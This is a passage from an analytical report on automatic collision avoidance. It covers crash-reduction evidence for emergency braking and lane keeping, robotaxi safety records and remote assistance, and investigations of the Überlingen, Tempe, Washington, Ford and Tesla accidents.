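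The first large US estimates came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared crash rates in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. The systems were still optional, so the study could compare cars of the same model with and without them. Warnings alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 27%, and warnings with automatic braking by 50%. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) estimated that automatic braking on every vehicle would have prevented at least 700,000 crashes in 2013.

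Cicchino also studied a system that braked without first warning the driver. It reduced front-to-rear crashes by 43%, more than the warning did, even though it worked only up to 19 miles per hour. This is the clearest evidence for automatic initiation by itself, because drivers had no alert to respond to.

A larger study came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which car manufacturers and the US road-safety regulator pool their data. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment records to police reports from 13 states for 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes.

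| | Reduction with warning only | Reduction with warning and braking | Further reduction from adding braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, all front-to-rear crashes | 27% | 50% | 32% |
| Cicchino, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% | 45% |
| Aukema and colleagues, all front-to-rear crashes | 16% | 49% | 39% |
| Aukema and colleagues, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If 100 crashes would have happened with neither system, Aukema and colleagues' figures imply that 84 would still happen with a warning alone and 51 with a warning and braking, which is 39% fewer than with a warning alone.

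Warnings alone prevented between a third and just over half as many crashes as warnings with automatic braking. In the inequality for deciding who should act, this suggests that r, the chance that the operator responds correctly in time, is well below m, the chance that the machine does. But these figures cover only drivers who would otherwise have crashed, which excludes most drivers who see brake lights ahead, because they stop without help.

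Automatic initiation also helped in lane keeping, but by much less than in braking. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found no significant reduction in single-vehicle road-departure crashes for cars that only warned of a lane departure. Cars that could also steer briefly back into the lane had 5.3% fewer such crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. A system that relies on painted lines can't help where there are none, and a brief steering correction may not save a driver who has fallen asleep.

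### How far the comparison can be trusted

The PARTS researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they couldn't calculate crashes per mile. They used a method called quasi-induced exposure instead, which counts how often cars were hit from behind as a measure of how much they drove in traffic:

effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, for cars with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, for cars without it)

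Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and other vehicles hit them from behind 1,000 times. If cars with AEB were also hit from behind 1,000 times but hit the vehicle ahead only 510 times, AEB would be 49% effective. The researchers also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the type of vehicle.

These adjustments can't remove every difference between the groups. Cautious people may have been more willing to pay for optional automatic braking, which would make it look more effective than it was. If they had accounted for most of the benefit, the effect should have shrunk as the system became standard and ordinary buyers got it too. But PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), which linked 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles to their equipment, again found a 49%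 reduction. The effect grew from 46% in cars of model years 2015–2017 to 52% in those of 2021–2023.

The estimate for warnings varies more, from 27% in the earlier study to 16% in the later one. The two studies used different methods and different cars, so the gap might not mean that warnings became less useful. Researchers can't easily settle this with newer cars, because by the time of the 2025 studies too few new models had only a warning to be analysed separately. The direct comparison therefore rests on older vehicles.

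AEB also adds force when a driver brakes too gently, so some of its advantage over a warning comes from cases in which the driver had already started braking. The crash data don't separate these cases from those in which the driver did nothing. The low-speed system's 43% still suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a warning.

### Crashes that automatic braking misses

The benefit of front crash prevention depends on what the car is about to hit. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports a study of more than 160,000 crashes, in which the technology reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, with motorcycles by 41%, and with medium or heavy trucks by 38%. The system starts the manoeuvre in all three cases, so the differences must come from other parts of the process, such as detection and the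 distance needed to stop.

Pedestrians and cyclists benefit far less. PARTS found that automatic braking designed to detect them reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few cases for that figure to be statistically reliable. A person can step out from behind a parked van too close for the car to stop, even if it brakes instantly, and a small, dark figure is harder to recognise than the back of a car.

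Newer cars can also brake for crossing traffic at intersections. The US motoring organisation AAA tested four 2026 models with this function in 74 runs on a closed course and released the results on 12 November 2026. According to CollisionWeek, all four avoided every collision in a standard left-turn test, but all except the Tesla Model Y crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

The Hyundai Tucson also failed to respond when its driver turned left without signalling, probably because its computer used the turn signal to predict where the car was going. If so, automatic braking still depended on the driver signalling first, and a driver who forgets to signal may also have failed to see the oncoming car.

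A good result in a standard test may not show much about how a car will perform in a slightly different encounter. Automatic initiation also doesn't protect against a threat that the car has failed to detect.

### Switching it off and overriding it

Drivers can also turn these systems off. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars brought to dealerships for servicing and found front crash prevention on in about 93% of them, but lane-keeping systems on in only about half.

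Annoyance probably explains much of the gap. Lane warnings can sound several times on an ordinary trip, whenever a driver cuts a corner or changes lanes without signalling, whereas emergency braking may not act for years. Drivers tend to tolerate a vibrating seat or steering wheel better than a beep, perhaps because passengers don't notice it. Default settings also matter. In many cars, automatic braking comes back on each time the car starts, so a driver who dislikes it has to switch it off on every trip. A system that keeps its last setting can stay off for years after an irritated driver switches it off once.

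The PARTS figures are based on whether a car was built with AEB, because the researchers didn't know whether it was on at the time of the crash. The figures therefore already include the effect of drivers switching it off. If AEB was on in 93% of cars, and drivers who switched it off were otherwise typical, a 49% average reduction implies about 53% for cars with the system on. Drivers would have to switch AEB off in about 70% of cars for the average reduction to fall to the 16% that warnings achieved. Lane-keeping systems are much closer to losing their benefit, because they prevent fewer crashes to begin with and more drivers turn them off.

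A driver can also override AEB during an emergency. In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly cancels or prevents automatic braking, and turning the steering wheel sharply can do the same. Manufacturers allow this deliberately because a driver may be pulling out to overtake or accelerating to clear a railway crossing, and the system could misclassify either as an imminent crash. Hard braking during a swerve also uses up tyre grip that the car needs for steering. The override also lets the driver quickly keep the car moving if the system has detected an obstacle that doesn't exist.

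The design assumes that a driver who presses the pedal is awake and has a plan. That assumption fails when a driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake, because the computer cannot distinguish that press from a deliberate one. It can also fail when a driver steers in alarm without knowing where to go. Designers can require a harder or faster press before the car stops braking, which makes accidental overrides rarer but false activations harder to stop. The steering experiment with stiff and soft wheels found the same trade-off.

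This override is a form of management by exception, but it differs from the switch on an F-16's control stick, which has only one meaning. Drivers use the accelerator constantly for ordinary driving, so the computer has to infer whether they want to overrule it. Crash statistics don't show how often it infers wrongly, because a police report looks the same whether the driver suppressed the brakes or the system never detected the obstacle.

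### The cost of braking for nothing

Automatic braking can cause a crash if it activates needlessly. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a software update could trigger false collision warnings or sudden braking, even in cars that had worked properly for months.

False braking could also distort the PARTS estimates. The method assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often other vehicles hit a car from behind. If needless braking caused more of those crashes, AEB would look more effective than it is, because the researchers would attribute the extra crashes to more driving. For example, if AEB made a car 5% more likely to be struck from behind, the true reduction in striking the vehicle ahead would be about 46% instead of 49%.

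Even with an error of that size, AEB would still reduce crashes overall. If a group of cars without AEB would strike others 100 times and be struck 100 times, the same cars with AEB would strike others about 54 times and be struck 105 times, for a total of 159 crashes instead of 200. To cancel the benefit, AEB would have to make cars about a third more likely to be struck. The PARTS figures alone can't rule this out, but it would require a very large amount of needless braking.

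Test drivers in experimental cars experience hard braking more often. The technology site TechCrunch obtained workplace-injury records for people who supervise self-driving cars made by Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Current Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

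BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives more detail from the same investigation. Transdev, a contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking for debris that wasn't there. Some stops followed a "nogo" event, in which the self-driving system shuts down because of an internal fault, so the car can brake hard without having detected an obstacle.

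Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with human operators. Zoox said that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Zoox's point about frequency is fair, but the cases show that F, the loss from a needless manoeuvre, includes injuries to people in the car even when it hits nothing. Test drivers also have a harder job than passengers because they have to stay ready to take over from a system that can brake without warning.

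### Cars with no driver

In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, every escape manoeuvre starts automatically. Waymo has by far the longest public record of driverless operation. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles versus 3.77). Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% lower, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes.

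These reductions come from more than automatic escape manoeuvres. A robotaxi doesn't drink, look at a phone or speed because it is late, and it can slow down early enough that no emergency develops. Its crash figures therefore reflect everything about how it drives, whereas AEB changes only what happens in the last couple of seconds before a possible crash. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, while PARTS found an 8.5% reduction for ordinary cars with pedestrian braking. Both kinds of car brake automatically, so the mode of initiation explains little of this difference by itself. Waymo's cars have more sensors and also control the speed at which they approach a crossing.

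The results vary greatly by type of crash. The table shows Waymo's estimates for crashes with injuries.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least because they include those in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was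 waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

These figures are somewhat reassuring about needless braking. If Waymo's cars often stopped abruptly in traffic, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, yet they do so less often. But when Waymo's software contributed to a serious crash, it had usually been too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place.

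### Independent checks and the limits of the comparison

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS examined an earlier period, from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers often don't report small crashes, but federal rules at the time made robotaxi companies report even a scraped undercarriage. Three researchers therefore read each robotaxi incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two had to agree, or they discussed the case until they did. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% possibly reportable.

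IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes involving Waymo's cars in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance in a sample of only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had mistakenly excluded nearly 140 reportable Waymo crashes.

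IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The two analyses agree less about individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, its weakest result except for Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, its strongest result for any city. The analyses cover different years and types of crash, and they compare Waymo's cars with different human drivers. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, but Waymo adjusted its benchmark for the streets where its cars drive most, which are often busier and more dangerous. That adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

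Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

Other limits are harder to put a number on:

- The average human driver includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and cars too old to have AEB. An alert driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison.
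- The benchmarks exclude freeways, where speeds are higher.
- Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so an injury from hard braking alone wouldn't appear.

The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles in its record were driven by versions of the system that no longer exist. A change could make the cars safer than the average suggests, or it could introduce a new fault.

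Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these events don't appear in the crash statistics. Initiating collision avoidance faster wouldn't fix this failure, because the cars misjudged where they should be driving.

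IIHS president David Harkey said in July 2026 that driverless cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He thinks researchers will need much more data, perhaps over several years, before they can draw broad conclusions (WTOP, 2026). The evidence is already strong for Waymo's cars on the city streets where they have driven most. It doesn't extend to Waymo's competitors, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

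### What remote staff can do in an emergency

Robotaxi companies employ people who help the cars remotely, but they don't act as emergency drivers. Waymo (2024) says that its software controls the vehicle at all times, including while it waits for a remote worker's answer and after it receives one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the software requests information about a confusing situation, such as a road closure, and can use or reject the advice it gets.

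Here the human proposes and the machine decides, which is the reverse of management by consent. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a separate US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a car remotely, and only when the car has already stopped.

Waymo told the US Senate that its remote workers don't monitor live video for problems, TechYes reports. About 70 of them are on duty for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, according to Futurism.

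Even a remote worker who happened to be watching would usually be too late. Waymo gives the one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. The video has to reach the worker and the command has to travel back, so the connection alone takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Drivers who are already in the car take an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations. If a remote worker reacted as quickly, a robotaxi at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 35 to 38 metres before it began to brake. An automatic system that brakes at 8 m/s² could have stopped in 12 metres plus the distance it covered while detecting the threat.

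Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven refused to disclose how often these workers help their cars. Among the companies that gave figures, average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Remote staff only advise the cars at every company except Tesla, which lets them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla did not provide its delays.

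The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report disputes this, citing a case in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to US accident investigators. The software could have rejected the advice but didn't. The ability to refuse is useful only if the software, or a pilot given an RA, can recognise a mistake.

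The safety researcher Philip Koopman raises a related objection to the companies' language in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that even when a car is "in charge" of driving, a human may still perform part of the task. A worker who tells a car that it may pass a bus has influenced the drive, even without touching the steering. Because the companies keep secret how often workers give such help, nobody outside them can tell how much of Waymo's low crash rate depends on it.

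Relying on remote help also creates a risk that many cars will need it at once. A remote worker who can easily handle occasional requests from 43 cars can't answer all of them at the same time. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some sent requests for confirmation first. Stanford CIS quotes Waymo as saying that these requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

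Several companies program their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, if the cars can't contact remote staff in time. This is a sensible default on a street with somewhere to stop, but on a freeway without a shoulder, a stationary car is an obstacle, and other drivers have to start the avoidance manoeuvre.

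## What accident investigations show

Investigators of major accidents read the vehicles' recorders and reconstruct events second by second, so they can usually tell whether a driver overrode the automatic braking, which police reports don't show. They can also find out who was supposed to start the avoidance manoeuvre and who made that decision.

| Accident | Who was meant to start the manoeuvre | Who had decided that | Where coverage failed |
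|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Both crews, on a TCAS instruction | TCAS's designers and aviation authorities, years earlier | One crew made the wrong manoeuvre |
| Tempe, 2018 | The operator, in most emergencies | Uber, when it designed its software | One system was off, and neither the other system nor the operator acted in time |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | The driver, with the car as a backup | Ford | Nobody and nothing braked |
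| Washington, 2025 | Both crews, by eye | TCAS's designers, for flight near the ground | TCAS gives no resolution advisory (RA) at that height |
| Katy, 2026 | The car, unless the driver overrode it | Tesla | The driver overrode the system |
| Fairfield, 2026 | The driver, perhaps with the car | Tesla | Not yet established |

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS units, which worked as designed. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air-accident investigation agency, the BFU, calls TCAS "semi-automatic" because the computer chooses the manoeuvre but depends on the crew to fly it.

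| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew pushes the nose down just as TCAS commands "Climb, climb" | TCAS commands "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot has switched off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
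| 22 | | TCAS commands "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands "Increase climb" | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. BFU investigators believed the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first, and he had started speaking only seven seconds before the TCAS command.

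The Tupolev's TCAS was on and detected the threat, and its crew manoeuvred promptly but in the wrong direction, so only the last factor in the coverage product failed. All four factors succeeded in the Boeing, but everyone aboard still died. An aircraft with full coverage can still collide if the other aircraft's manoeuvre cancels out its own.

The Tupolev would have been much safer staying level than descending. With 36 seconds left, a standard response to a "Descend" RA takes an aircraft down about 740 feet, so if the Boeing had responded that way and the Tupolev had stayed level, they would have passed roughly that far apart. If both had made standard responses, the gap would have been nearly 1,500 feet. EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigation also showed that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

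The Boeing's response suggests that some of the responses classed as "weak" in radar studies of compliance may have been reasonable. According to TCAS data, the aircraft was descending at only 377 feet per minute eight seconds after the RA, and at 1,222 after 12 seconds. These figures lag slightly behind its true motion, but EUROCONTROL, which scores responses at eight seconds, would probably have classed this one as too weak. The German investigators judged that the crew had reacted correctly.

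### Why the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller

The Tupolev's flight manual supported both following the controller and following the RA. It described TCAS as an additional instrument, and said the most important means of avoiding a collision was to carry out controllers' instructions correctly and keep a lookout. But it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA. International rules, which now give TCAS priority, were also unclear at the time. With no clear rule for conflicting instructions, the crew had to decide within a few seconds which to follow.

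The commander and the instructor had little experience with TCAS. They had studied it in a classroom and in a parked aircraft, but had never practised an RA in a simulator. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made 12 flights abroad in aircraft with TCAS and the instructor had made four. According to their airline, neither had ever received a real RA.

The commander saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but at night, with no horizon for reference, he couldn't judge its height or path. When the RA came, the Boeing looked about as big as a 2-millimetre object a metre away. The controller then told the crew that the traffic was to their right, when it was to their left.

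The controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his radar, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also disconnected his telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger tried 11 times to call him without getting through. TCAS is meant to prevent a collision when air traffic control fails like this, but the controller's late instruction reached the crew before the TCAS advisory and undermined it.

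TCAS can reverse a resolution advisory (RA) when a crew flies the wrong way, but the version in use first required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, so TCAS did not reverse the RA. Engineers had already developed a correction that would have triggered the reversal, and the Boeing's crew could then have climbed clear.

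Airbus presents its autopilot link, which flies the RA automatically, as a response to this accident. The link might not have prevented the collision, because the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's vertical control to follow the controller in the same second that the RA arrived. With the autopilot off, the Airbus function only shows the pilot what to do, so the crew would still have had to choose between the RA and the controller's instruction. If they had left the autopilot on and set the lower altitude on it, the function would have turned the descent into a climb, and they would have had to intervene to stop the climb. Automatic initiation would have helped most if the RA had come a few seconds earlier, before the pilots had committed to descending.

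### Tempe: a car that waited for its operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own sensors and software, and one operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of an automated system that relied on a person to respond in an emergency.

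The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Volvo had made it possible to disable AEB this way, and both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if they conflicted.

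That left Uber's software and the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
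| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second wait |
| 1 | 43 mph | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The wait ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator starts to steer |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software didn't recognise the threat. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. The software also made no allowance for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

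Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried about false alarms. The wait applied whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking very quickly. During that second, the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over. But the car did not alert her that the wait had begun.

After the wait, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the crash completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently. The car therefore braked only gently when a collision was unavoidable, even though hitting at a lower speed might have made the crash survivable.

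The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of the wait. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The table shows estimates for braking that started at that moment, assuming the woman's position didn't change.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up by 5 m/s² each second (Uber's limits at the time) | 35 mph |
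| Up to 7 m/s², building up by 20 m/s² each second (the rate Uber later allowed) | 23 mph |
| Up to 9 m/s², about the most the road allowed, building up at the same faster rate | 16 mph |

Removing the wait alone would have made little difference, because the software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Removing both restrictions would have cut the impact speed by about 40%. If the vehicle had also braked as hard as the road allowed, the impact speed would have fallen by more than half. The woman would also have had a little longer to walk clear.

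### Would the Volvo's own brakes have worked?

Volvo simulated the crash with its automatic emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in that result, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian system was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about 44. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the encounter on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

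A warning alone would probably not have been enough. In the simulation, Volvo's collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator had taken three seconds to take control after Uber's software alerted her that it was disengaging. At that pace, she would have needed more time than Volvo's warning allowed, and far more than the 0.2 seconds she had after Uber's warning.

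### The operator's part

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. If she had been watching the road, she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, which investigators thought was probably enough.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Yet its investigators also concluded from research that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, an argument Bainbridge had made 35 years before the crash. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, so she had often seen the system work without a problem.

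Uber also had reason to know that its operators weren't always watching the road. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the cameras inside the cars. Investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's videos. Until autumn 2017, a second person rode in each car to record unusual events. Uber removed that person after installing a tablet that made recording easier. This allowed it to run more cars but left nobody else in the car to notice if the operator looked away.

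Long before the crash, Uber decided to rely on the operator to cover for the missing AEB and the software's delay, then gave her another task and took away her colleague. Any one of these decisions might have been acceptable if the other protections had worked.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then it had:

- kept Volvo's warning and AEB on in self-driving mode, after changing its own radar frequency and agreeing rules for which system's braking command took priority
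- removed the one-second wait, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash
- made the software remember an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere
- put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The incompatibility that had led the companies to disable the AEB was therefore overcome within nine months. In Uber's simulation of the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Uber also reported no increase in needless hard braking without the wait. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show whether the original worry about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

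### Washington: too low for an advisory

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile south-east of Washington's Reagan National Airport as the jet approached the airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

The jet's TCAS was on and working. It gave the crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the aircraft were about 300 feet above the river, and TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. Its designers set this limit decades earlier because a vertical escape is risky near the ground and busy approaches would produce many needless alarms.

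This is a failure of the first factor in the coverage product. TCAS was on and had detected the helicopter but couldn't issue an RA, so linking it to the jet's autopilot would have changed nothing.

The two crews therefore had to avoid each other by eye, with a controller's help. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter's crew were wearing night-vision goggles and believed they could see the jet. They were flying above the maximum altitude for their route, and a blocked radio transmission had kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. Their helicopter had no integrated system to alert them to traffic.

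The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes how investigators simulated the encounter to see whether newer equipment would have helped. Equipping the Black Hawk with a development version of ACAS Xr, the helicopter member of the ACAS X family, cut the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half, even with the jet's altitude limits unchanged. AVweb reports that investigators thought ACAS Xa, the airliner version, could also have reduced the risk significantly.

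That is a large benefit from equipping only one aircraft, but it could still leave almost half of the original risk. The benefit would also depend on the helicopter's crew following the RA. In EUROCONTROL's survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an RA was that they had seen the other aircraft. This crew believed they had seen it too. If they were looking at the wrong lights, they might have confidently declined an RA. An automatic response would have started the manoeuvre anyway, although the crew could have stopped it.

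In its presentation, the NTSB also favours more useful traffic alerts. TCAS announces only "Traffic, traffic", while a newer kind of system can say where to look, how far away the other aircraft is and whether it is descending. The crew would still carry out the manoeuvre themselves but would be less likely to mistake one aircraft for another.

### Two Fords that didn't brake

A similar design limit affected two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in 2024. Both were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on freeways while the driver watches the road. Each hit a stationary car at night, killing one person in San Antonio, Texas, and two in Philadelphia. According to the NTSB's 2026 findings, neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked.

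The US road-safety regulator reported in 2025 that Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to avoid false detections and needless braking. Both cars were travelling faster than that. Their separate emergency braking might still have acted, but it didn't.

Ford's limit is understandable, because radar can easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard at 70 mph for no reason is dangerous. But it left the driver, backed only by the emergency brakes, responsible for avoiding stopped cars, which are among the most dangerous hazards on a freeway. A driver who has seen the car slow smoothly for moving traffic hundreds of times has little reason to expect it to ignore a stopped car, whereas every airline pilot learns about TCAS's altitude limit in training.

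### Katy and Fairfield: a foot on the accelerator and a sleeping driver

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. Local authorities first said the car's driver-assistance system was on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, and the driver never touched the brake.

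The collision avoidance system was on but then became unable to act, because Tesla, like other manufacturers, lets drivers override it with the accelerator. The driver said that he had passed out. If so, he overrode the system unintentionally. An unconscious driver's leg can hold down the pedal, whereas an unconscious F-16 pilot is unlikely to stop an automatic recovery by accident, because doing so requires a separate switch.

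The preliminary findings establish that the car accelerated because the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why the driver pressed it. Tesla's head of AI said the pedal was still down after the crash, which is consistent with the driver being unconscious or mistaking it for the brake. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the investigation isn't finished.

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, another Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends (2026) reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but that they had not independently confirmed the system was active at impact.

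If the system was on, the car failed to respond to a brightly marked obstruction, and its driver monitoring failed to deal with a sleeping driver. Tesla's manual says that the camera-based monitoring doesn't activate in poor light, though nobody has shown that this happened in Fairfield. If the system was off, a driver simply fell asleep at the wheel, and the crash would be evidence for more automation. The car's data logs could show whether the system was on.

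### Failing to act and overriding wrongly

These accidents call for different remedies. In Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia, the person who was supposed to intervene did not do so effectively, and automatic braking would have helped. In Katy, the driver overrode the car's system, so making the car act sooner would not have prevented the crash unless the driver's ability to override it with the pedal had also been limited.

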